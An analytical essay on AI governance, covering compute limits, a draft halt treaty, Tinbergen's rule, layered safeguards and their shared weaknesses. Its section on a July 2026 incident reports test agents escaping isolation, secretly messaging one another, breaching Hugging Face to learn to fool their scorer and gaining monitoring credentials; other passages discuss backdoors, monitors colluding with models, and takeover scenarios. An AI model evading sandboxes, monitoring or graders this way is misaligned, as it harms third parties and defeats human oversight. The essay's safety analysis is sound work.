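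| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits under the 10^24 limit after | 16 H100s can do it in a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 3.9 years |

Matching the models that existed when the ban began would not in itself be a catastrophe, because the world had already survived them. But as progress continued at a threefold rate each year, the same limit would, after another two years, allow the equivalent of a run nine times larger than the original.

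The true rate is uncertain and may not be steady. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another invention like it would shorten the 5.7 years to 3.9. A ban on large runs might slow progress, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Developers have repeatedly found ways to match existing capabilities with less compute, but that doesn't prove that small runs will ever produce a superintelligence.

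Officials could try to offset a threefold yearly improvement by cutting both the training limit and the largest unmonitored cluster by two-thirds every year. The cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year and to about one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

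A ban on research alone would also fail, because developers could keep using known methods and make their models more capable by training them with more chips. Stopping progress therefore requires restricting both compute and research.

### A joint package

The other parts of the agreement address gaps that a limit on training would leave. Such a limit is hard to enforce if inspectors don't know where the chips are. Tracking only new chips would leave existing ones available for a secret project. That could be dangerous even if they made up a small share of the world's total, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. Asking owners to declare their chips voluntarily would not reassure anyone, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some. Inspections among members don't constrain a country that refuses to join, so the agreement also includes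 export controls and the threat of force.

Scher and colleagues argue that these components are necessary for the plan to succeed. The leading candidate for a single sufficient policy is therefore a set of measures that all have to work. Although it is one treaty, it contains many rules that many governments would need to enforce.

Some parts are necessary only in this particular design. If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, nobody would need to monitor how chips were used. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring instead because it preserves the benefits of existing AI. Chips with secure built-in monitoring might not need to be gathered into declared sites, though developing them might take two to five years. The research restrictions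 seem harder to replace, because a world without AI chips would still have ordinary computers, and better algorithms could eventually make those dangerous.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky, whose question can be answered with a package. But it does remove one attraction of a halt, that it sounds simpler than the alternatives. The draft for carrying out the instruction "Stop building it" has 15 articles and leaves many details for later.

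### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues don't intend the halt to be permanent. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The suggested conditions also include strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. They say the details are open to debate, and the agreement contains no test that would trigger its end.

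Critics on LessWrong complained that this amounts to no exit plan. A defender replied that the agreement creates an international body that can change the rules, and that this body could decide whether to end the halt once researchers produced credible safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to build or use. The defender thought any more specific plan would be fake, because people will later know much more about the problem.

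One critic, who preferred Plan A, answered that a body which starts approving more capable AI has in effect adopted Plan A. In that case, the disagreement is mostly about what to do before then. He wanted researchers to study the most capable models they could safely control, since smarter AI systems can help with alignment research and are useful subjects for experiments. He thought the agreement's research ban would slow this work considerably, and counted that as a major point against the agreement. He also worried about how long such a regime would last, because this kind of regime often broke down in war games he and his colleagues had run.

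Another commenter thought the international body could solve the problem by granting exceptions to safety researchers who could show that they needed more computing power. The draft allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations and other activities that officials consider safe, but the council would have to accept each one, and either the United States or China could veto any of them.

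The same rule makes the end of the halt depend heavily on those two governments. Changing the agreement requires consensus between them, so either could block a relaxation even if the other thought alignment was solved. Either could also leave with 12 months' notice. A country that leaves is supposed to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to force if it tries to build superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China because carrying it out could start a war between them.

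The critics are right that the agreement is vague about when the halt would end, though as the defender says, nobody can yet write a good test for safe superintelligence. The vagueness would do little harm if a halt could reliably last until researchers had solved alignment. But if halts tend to collapse, a ban that slows alignment research could leave the world in the same danger when the race resumes. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long pause because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

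## One policy against several kinds of catastrophe

The case for a halt is mostly about loss of control. Governments must also worry about misuse, great-power war and authoritarian lock-in, and a policy that deals with one of these risks may do nothing about the others or make them worse. Economists have studied a similar problem since the mid-twentieth century, when governments were trying to manage employment, prices and trade at the same time.

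### Tinbergen's rule

In 1952, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. Targets are the results the government wants, and instruments are the things it can set directly, such as tax rates.

Take a government that wants to cut unemployment by 2 percentage points and its trade deficit by $10 billion. Each extra $1 billion of public spending cuts unemployment by 0.1 points, but it also adds $0.5 billion to the deficit because people buy more imports. Spending another $20 billion would meet the unemployment target and leave the deficit $10 billion larger. Now let the government devalue its currency as well, with each 1% of devaluation cutting unemployment by 0.1 points and the deficit by $2 billion. If s is the extra spending in billions of dollars and d is the devaluation in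 per cent, the government has to solve

0.1s + 0.1d = 2

2d − 0.5s = 10

The answer is s = 12 and d = 8. Neither instrument could hit both targets alone.

The rule has an exception for targets that share a cause. A town that wants dry cellars and dry roads has two targets, but raising the river wall achieves both. Similarly, in the cut-set example, one measure was enough only while every route to catastrophe depended on the same training run.

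Safety targets are also easier to meet than Tinbergen's because they are upper limits rather than exact values. In the example, a devaluation of 20% would cut unemployment by 2 points and the deficit by $40 billion. That overshoots a target of exactly $10 billion, but a government that wanted a cut of *at least* $10 billion could use devaluation alone. One instrument can therefore satisfy any number of limits if it reduces every risk enough.

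A single policy instrument may not be enough when it lowers one risk but raises another. Let x be how strictly governments enforce a halt, and suppose the risk of loss of control is 20 − 3x per cent. Suppose also that the risk of lock-in is 4 + x per cent, because strict enforcement requires powers that a ruler could abuse. Keeping loss of control to at most 5 per cent requires x to be at least 5, but keeping lock-in to at most 6 per cent requires x to be at most 2, so no value of x does both. Governments would need a second instrument, such as independent courts that make the new powers harder to abuse.

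Side effects of this kind are normal. Tinbergen's entry *Targets and Instruments*, in a 2018 dictionary of economics, rejects some politicians' belief that each instrument affects only its own target. According to del Rio and Howlett (2013), in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*, he also recognised that governments often need extra tools to control the side effects of the main tool. They think the rule has little use outside the simplest cases, because policies can reinforce or contradict one another in ways that can't be seen by counting instruments. For AI, asking which risks a policy would increase is more useful than counting its targets.

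### Four courses and four dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's report of May 2025, compares four courses the world might take. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it to impose a halt. In the second, a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In the third, a light-touch approach, companies make most decisions, much as they do now. In the fourth, a threat of sabotage, rival powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far.

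MIRI rates how much of each danger every course involves:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI gives most of its reasons in a summary published in April 2026. A halt would stop companies from building a superintelligence before they know how to steer it. The monitoring that enforces the halt would also help against misuse, and countries that set it up together would be less likely to fight over AI. The report rates lock-in higher than the other dangers, and MIRI accepts in the summary that any safe path probably leaves fewer parties in control of AI.

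A national project could guard its models well, which explains the low rating for misuse. But it would race to build AI systems that nobody knows how to control, and rivals might attack before it succeeded. Success would give one government power over all the others. MIRI doubts that this government would keep its power for long, because the AI systems would probably end up with it.

The light-touch approach does nothing about loss of control. It would probably also lead companies to release very capable models openly, and terrorists could use these to develop biological weapons. MIRI considers war and lock-in somewhat less likely than under a national project because the race would be quieter and more organisations would take part. MIRI does not expect the approach to last, since governments are unlikely to leave companies in charge of a technology that determines military power.

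Threats of sabotage might keep AI below the dangerous level, but countries could still build advanced systems for economic reasons, and an act of sabotage could start a war. Under this approach, projects must also be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt them. The summary doesn't explain the medium rating for lock-in.

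These ratings are MIRI's judgements, and it attaches no probabilities to them. They seem to apply to a halt that works. The report lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but a halt that collapsed after five years, or that a secret project evaded, would not have a low risk of loss of control.

Anyone who accepts the table should prefer the halt, however much weight they give to each danger, because no other course does better in any column. Raising just one rating, the risk of lock-in under a halt, to high would change this. The light-touch approach and the threat of sabotage would then each do better on lock-in, and people would have to decide how much lock-in matters compared with extinction.

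The table also doesn't show that a halt is sufficient against all four dangers. Someone who insists on a low risk of each would reject every course, including the halt. MIRI's summary calls a halt the only sufficient response, while the report says it is "not a complete strategy". Both can be true if a halt prevents disaster for now but people still have to work out what to do afterwards.

### Models that already exist

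The low misuse rating also depends on when the halt begins, because people could keep using models finished before it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a halt must cover every dangerous activity, possibly including the use of models, whereas the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mostly restricts training.

The use of a dangerous model is easier to control if the model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can refuse dangerous requests or switch it off. If people have downloaded the model, they can run their own copies and remove the safeguards. A government might find the largest users through their chips, but someone who needs advice on making a pathogen may not need many chips.

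If today's models created a 0.1% risk each year of a catastrophic attack, and every further year of development doubled it, a 20-year halt starting now would leave a total misuse risk of about 2%. A halt starting in three years would fix the yearly risk at 0.8% and leave a total of about 15% over the same period. With a limit of 10%, the same policy would be sufficient now but not in three years.

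The yearly risk could fall if defences improved. MIRI's report mentions screening for pathogens as one way to protect the world from an AI that has escaped its developers. MIRI is pessimistic about relying on defences while AI keeps advancing, but a halt would give defenders a better chance because the attackers' models would no longer be improving every few months. Defence and a halt work well together, but defence is a separate policy that somebody has to fund.

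### Centralising development

Some proposals would merge the leading Western AI companies into one project. The main attraction is that companies would no longer have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what else a merger would change.

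It finds that competition between Western developers would probably fall, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, for instance when companies look for faults in each other's systems.

Merging the West's AI projects could ease or intensify competition with China. A project with all the West's computing power might build a longer lead and then use it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing the American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

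Merging AI developers into a single project would almost certainly concentrate power. With several developers, outsiders can buy access to advanced AI because each company needs customers, and rival experts can notice and expose wrongdoing. A single project would have closer ties to the government and less reason to share its best systems.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup. A few insiders might build in this loyalty secretly. Forethought thinks such loyalties would be easier to hide in a single AI project because fewer independent experts could look for them.

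The trade-off can be close enough that a modest disagreement about safeguards changes whether a merger reduces the total risk. Suppose that with several projects, the risk of loss of control is 20% and the risk of a coup is 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%. If a merger changes the risks to 15% and 12%, the total rises to 25.2%. If safeguards hold the coup risk after the merger to 8%, the total falls to 21.8%.

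The note suggests such safeguards, including letting many companies sell access to the project's models and limiting its right to lobby politicians. But it notes that the project or the government could later drop these rules, while a company with competitors has to keep its customers. It concludes, while stressing that this is very uncertain, that centralising is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power. Sharing control among several governments might reduce the problem. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that option, mostly in unfinished work that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

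### The powers needed to enforce a halt

A halt would concentrate power too, even though nobody would be building a superintelligence. Under the draft agreement, officials would track chips, inspect data centres and monitor researchers. A ruler could use the same powers against opponents.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, but argue that the present course is much more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit the new risks.

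The comparison with one to ten people applies only if the superintelligence obeys them. MIRI thinks it probably wouldn't. If MIRI is right, the present course leads to loss of control and those few people never rule. So the reply is strongest for readers who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism can accept the surveillance for the simpler reason that a bad government is better than extinction.

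The existing powers are only partly reassuring, because nuclear inspectors watch a small number of buildings and don't need to track the ideas of a few thousand programmers. How much worse the agreement would be than those powers depends on how far officials extended the research restrictions and for how many decades.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a halt carries the least risk of authoritarianism if countries build the off switch jointly and all accept the same obligations. If the United States first won the race and then imposed a halt on everyone else, nobody could check its power. Even a jointly built off switch would need protection. The report raises the questions of how to keep unauthorized people from using it and how to stop a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other AI systems.

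### A policy for any dangerous technology

A single policy could prevent several kinds of catastrophe by targeting the conditions that make all of them possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this approach in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

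His best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Physics happened to make this hard, but nobody knew that in advance. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everybody condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

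In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom considers two remedies that would work against many different "black balls," his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Extremely effective policing could stop individuals from using such a technology, and effective global governance could stop states from racing or striking first. In an extreme version of this policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, computers would check the recordings, and human officers would respond to anything suspicious.

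For AI, the policing would address misuse and the global governance would address war. Together they could also stop a company from building an uncontrollable system, if the authorities recognised the danger. In Tinbergen's terms, Bostrom's instruments would reduce several risks at once. As he acknowledges, they could also increase the risk of permanent tyranny. A dictator who took over such a system would know about every conspiracy before it began, and no free country would be left to help the opposition.

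A halt on advanced AI needs far less surveillance than Bostrom describes, as long as inspectors can monitor data centres without monitoring most people. That would change if people could train dangerous models on home computers. The strongest reason to restrict research on training methods early may be to avoid ever having to choose between mass surveillance and having no protection against such models.

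### Disempowerment without a dangerous system

Even Bostrom's remedies depend on an act that someone can recognise as dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that may involve no such act. People gradually lose their influence because companies, governments and cultural institutions stop needing them.

A government depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to keep them fairly content. Companies need workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, these incentives would weaken, although elections and property rights might remain in place for some time. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since a government can more easily ignore its citizens when it doesn't depend on their taxes.

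The losses could reinforce each other. A company that replaces its managers with AI may grow faster than its competitors, which then have to do the same. The richest companies could use their money to persuade governments to relax the rules, and AI-written news and entertainment could make the change seem normal. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment in the usual sense would not be enough.

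While voters still have power, they could notice what is happening and vote to stop it. They could tax the owners of AI, share out the proceeds and reserve some decisions for humans. But the process is dangerous because it weakens the people who would have to reverse it, and a country that acted early might fall behind others that didn't. It is hard to say how likely the whole sequence is, because no society has ever stopped needing most of its people.

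A halt would help by limiting the jobs AI can take over. MIRI also expects a long moratorium to give people time to adapt to a disrupted labour market. But the draft agreement deliberately keeps existing AI available, and companies could spend years finding new uses for it without training anything above the limit. If the models available at the start could already do most office work, the halt would prevent superintelligence, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would continue.

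Banning a particular system wouldn't solve this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence in important institutions, and strengthening people's control over those institutions. Governments would have to keep such measures in place for as long as AI could do people's work more cheaply, even after a halt ended and even if researchers had solved alignment.

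## Packages of partial measures

A government that worries about several dangers will probably adopt several measures, and some of them will fail. Whether the package still provides enough protection depends on how the measures combine. A redundant package prevents the catastrophe if any one of its measures works, while a joint package needs all of them to work.

A package of partial measures can be redundant or joint, like the locks on a bank vault with three doors. If the doors stand one behind another in a corridor, a thief has to get through all three, so the package is redundant. If each door opens onto a different street, one bad lock lets the thief in, so the package is joint. Adding a door makes the vault safer in the first case and less safe in the second.

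### Reliability arithmetic

Suppose five safeguards each fail 20% of the time, independently. In a redundant package, where any one safeguard is enough, the catastrophe happens only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.032%. In a joint package, where all five parts are needed, parts that each work 90% of the time all work together only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. For the whole package to work 90% of the time, each part would have to work about 97.9% of the time.

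The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues is largely a joint package, but governments can add redundancy to each part. If each part works 90% of the time and gets an equally reliable, independent backup, each part with its backup works 99% of the time, and the whole package works 95% of the time. The draft's several ways of searching for hidden chips back one another up in this way.

A developer might align its model, protect it from thieves and stop insiders from using it to seize power. These measures form a joint package because each deals with a different danger, though they are easy to mistake for redundant layers of safety. If thieves copy the model, its alignment may not help, because they can retrain it.

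The figure of 0.032% also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and real ones often don't. A common-cause failure is one event or property that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a power cut that stops both an electric pump and its electric backup. Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all n safeguards. The chance that all of them fail is then roughly

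P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p = 20% and β = 10%, five safeguards fail together about 2% of the time, which is more than 60 times the figure for independent ones:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

Going from five safeguards to ten barely reduces the risk if they all share a weakness. Halving β would cut the risk to about 1%, so the money for five more safeguards would be better spent on reducing the shared weakness.

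### The case for layers

The psychologist James Reason compared the barriers in a complex system, such as a hospital, to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's model, each barrier has weaknesses, or holes, that open and close at random. A patient is harmed only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning mistakes or violations by front-line staff. Others are latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design, which may go unnoticed for years.

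Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection against human extinction into three layers in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction happens only if all three fail. If prevention has a 10% chance of failing, response has a 20% chance of failing after prevention fails, and resilience has a 5% chance of failing after both, the risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

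Halving any of these three probabilities halves the total, so someone with a limited budget should look for the layer that is cheapest to improve, even if it is a dull one such as storing food. This supports 1a3orn's worry that looking for one decisive policy draws attention to dramatic actions.

However, the approach suits a pandemic better than a hostile superintelligence. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence trying to kill everyone could deliberately target the people organising the response and then the people in the shelters. Most of the protection against loss of control may therefore have to come from prevention.

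Using several layers of safeguards has nonetheless become standard advice for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, recommends it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the report's Swiss cheese diagram and gives examples of layers, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking its use after release. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the report's assessment cautious, because current measures do not reliably prevent harm and there is little evidence of how well they work in real conditions.

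Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast layered defence with the search for one extremely reliable alignment technique. They doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when failure would be catastrophic. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would protect people far better than one that fails 1% of the time if the ten failed independently, but less well if they always failed together.

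### Safeguards that share a weakness

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied near-accidents with nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can add to the danger. He argued that a new component can cause failures of its own, that people who share a duty may each leave it to somebody else, and that people who feel well protected may take more risks.

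At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, causing a partial meltdown. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, people worried that cold would weaken the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The second seal in each joint partly reassured those who favoured launching, but the cold stiffened both seals and the shuttle broke apart.

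To account for Sagan's point, suppose again that independent safeguards each fail 20% of the time, but that each also has a 2% chance of causing the accident. The total risk is 21.6% with one safeguard, 6.6% with three and 9.6% with five, so the best number is three. This matters for AI because developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor may have the same blind spots as the model it watches, and might even help that model avoid detection.

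Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques. They listed seven conditions in which a technique might fail, then used published research and their own reasoning to judge which conditions threatened each technique. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, models that pretend early in training to be aligned, and AI systems that collude with each other. Another is a high "safety tax", the added expense or lost performance from making a system safe, which developers may refuse to accept.

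They sorted the techniques into three groups:

| Safety tax | Techniques | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rewarding answers that people rate highly; having an AI do the rating; using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | Almost all shared |
| Moderate | Having two AIs debate before a human judge; altering the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Largely different |
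| High | Building an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals; having a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs and training a stronger one on the results | Fewer, but developers may not pay for them |

The inexpensive techniques fit most easily into the way companies already train their models, which is also why they share many weaknesses. Combining debate with changes to a model's internal patterns would avoid almost all the listed failure conditions if the two are compatible, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved well in training and then generalised dangerously.

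These findings are judgements rather than measurements. Two techniques that could both fail after a jump in capabilities might still fail at different times, so the table cannot give a value for β. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and set aside monitoring, safety testing and governance, which might fail for different reasons. They do cite one experiment in which several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave when its input contained a particular trigger.

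The analysis also affects which research is worth funding. Suppose the current technique fails 10% of the time. Adding a technique that fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the current one also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 3% risk, although that technique is much less reliable by itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

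In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They already had a way to produce answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's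 scorer made no such check, so the effort could not have improved their results.

OpenAI has since described the safeguards in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got around it |
| Isolation from other agents | Agents got around it |
| Extra protections used in public products | OpenAI left them out of the test |
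| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI was not running it on this test |
| Security alerts | One sounded on 27 June, but staff let the test continue |
| Repairs on 5 and 6 July | Agents regained internet access by 8 July |

Several of these six failures had a common cause. OpenAI had given the agents an internal software service partly so that they would not need to contact the public internet directly. The agents came to use it as a message board and as their main route to the internet. Both kinds of isolation therefore depended on the same component. As Sagan would have predicted, something installed partly as a precaution became a way around the precautions.

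OpenAI also ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. In Reason's terms, this was a latent failure, because one management decision opened holes in several layers of defense before any agent did anything wrong.

Communication between people failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorized internet access a month before the June alert. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response did not understand the board's significance. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards.

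By then the agents had also entered OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. If an intruder who has escaped isolation can also interfere with monitoring, both safeguards can fail together, even if their designers built them separately.

OpenAI says that the missing layers would have helped. In a later experiment, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so one would expect the new version to catch it, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. METR did not assess how well the safeguards worked.

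OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls for every security goal and advises against assuming that any one of them is fully robust.

### Attackers that look for the holes

In Reason's model, holes line up by chance, but attackers look for them on purpose. The agents at OpenAI also told one another what they had found.

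Suppose three layers protect a system, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a hole in any given layer. A single agent has a one in a billion chance of getting through all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets through is about one in 830,000. But if they share their discoveries, they get through as long as, for each layer, at least one of them finds a hole. The chance of this is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, for each layer, and about 34% for all three. The layers have no weakness in common, but they can still fail together because the attackers cooperate.

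Copies of one model may also make similar choices. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack soon joined in. OpenAI describes some agents that refused and a few that tried to stop others from transferring private data, but too few to prevent the breach.

Investigators may also depend on the models they are investigating. METR had too many transcripts to read without help, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. According to Platformer, the researchers did not notice the model lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

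Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident is a major warning about more capable systems. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the publicly known cheating of six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, where they could weaken monitoring and draw in newer models. The agents in July made little effort to deceive people, and she is unsure whether the world will get such a clear warning again.

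Some readers were less alarmed. One listed several routes to a takeover, including nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup and the release of a biological agent, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra expected only the hidden operation by then. A third questioned the idea of "rogue agency", since communication and concealment may be useful to a system that tries very hard to finish a task, even if it has no wider aim. But whether or not this counts as rogue agency, a more capable system that behaved the same way could do more damage.

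OpenAI describes the behaviour as an outlier that required impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages that distracted the agents from their goals. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. Better isolation and monitoring may be enough if it is, but if the deeper problem is that training rewards models for getting around obstacles, more capable models will keep testing every new safeguard. OpenAI's findings give some support to the second view. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment in forbidden ways, and some earned rewards for it.

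The incident can't be used to estimate how often a complete set of safeguards would fail, because OpenAI had not switched all of them on. But it does suggest that counting safeguards is a poor way to estimate safety. The agents' clumsiness also helped people by causing an outage a week before the main attack. A more capable system might avoid such a conspicuous mistake.

### Weak rules as a first step

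Governments can also adopt partial measures one after another, with early ones making later ones easier. One reason to doubt this approach is Yudkowsky's claim that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says the force behind a ban has to be "uniform and universal". If a halt requires all five parts of a package, adopting only the first four may prevent nothing.

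But they may still make the fifth more likely. Suppose a complete package would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%, and that governments have a 10% chance of adopting it. A weak law that doesn't reduce the risk directly, but raises that chance to 13%, would lower the overall risk by 1.2 percentage points (0.03 × 40). If politicians instead conclude from the law that they have dealt with AI, and the chance falls to 8%, the law would raise the risk by 0.8 points.

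The nuclear rules that Yudkowsky admires also grew in stages. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, agreed on a partial test ban in 1963 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. By the time they negotiated the 1968 treaty, they already had an agency that could carry out inspections.

Weak AI rules could help in a similar way. A government can't limit how people use AI chips until it knows who has them, so a chip register would help any later regime. A safety institute would give officials practice at testing models before they had to decide whether to stop a project. Protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents could alert the public to dangers that companies would prefer to keep quiet.

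Some weak rules also reduce the risk a little by themselves. Security standards make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing a model, and export controls on chips may give other governments more time to agree on limits. Mandatory safety tests might catch a serious problem, although models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

The Hugging Face incident shows both the value and the limits of reporting rules. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a duty to report could not have made OpenAI disclose it sooner. A duty to report smaller warning signs might have helped more, since OpenAI staff had seen some in May. Once the incident was public, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. By early October 2026, however, the incident had led to voluntary pauses by OpenAI but no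 binding limit on training.

It is unclear whether weak rules usually lead to strong ones. Psychologists have studied a related "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. Beaman and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in 1983 and found mixed evidence, some of it for the opposite effect. The experiments were on individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about parliaments.

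Campaigners also have limited time, and working on a weak law leaves them less of it to campaign for a halt. Writing a statement in support of California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, takes an organisation an afternoon. But an organisation that moves all its staff to such laws may give up its best chance of winning a stronger one.

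Scher and colleagues also propose a staged version of their full agreement, which builds up to it slowly from the present situation, and steps that different actors could take immediately. The order matters because some parts depend on others. For example, inspectors have to find chips before they can monitor them.

Moving through the stages slowly has a drawback, because AI improves in the meantime. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year and the process takes five years, a training run at the agreed compute limit could by the end achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start.

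### A halt that waits for a trigger

Governments could also agree now on a halt that would start only if the danger became clear. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed such an agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in 2025. It would require strict oversight of development above a compute threshold, and an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company practices. The institutes could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable, for instance if a model came close to escaping human control.

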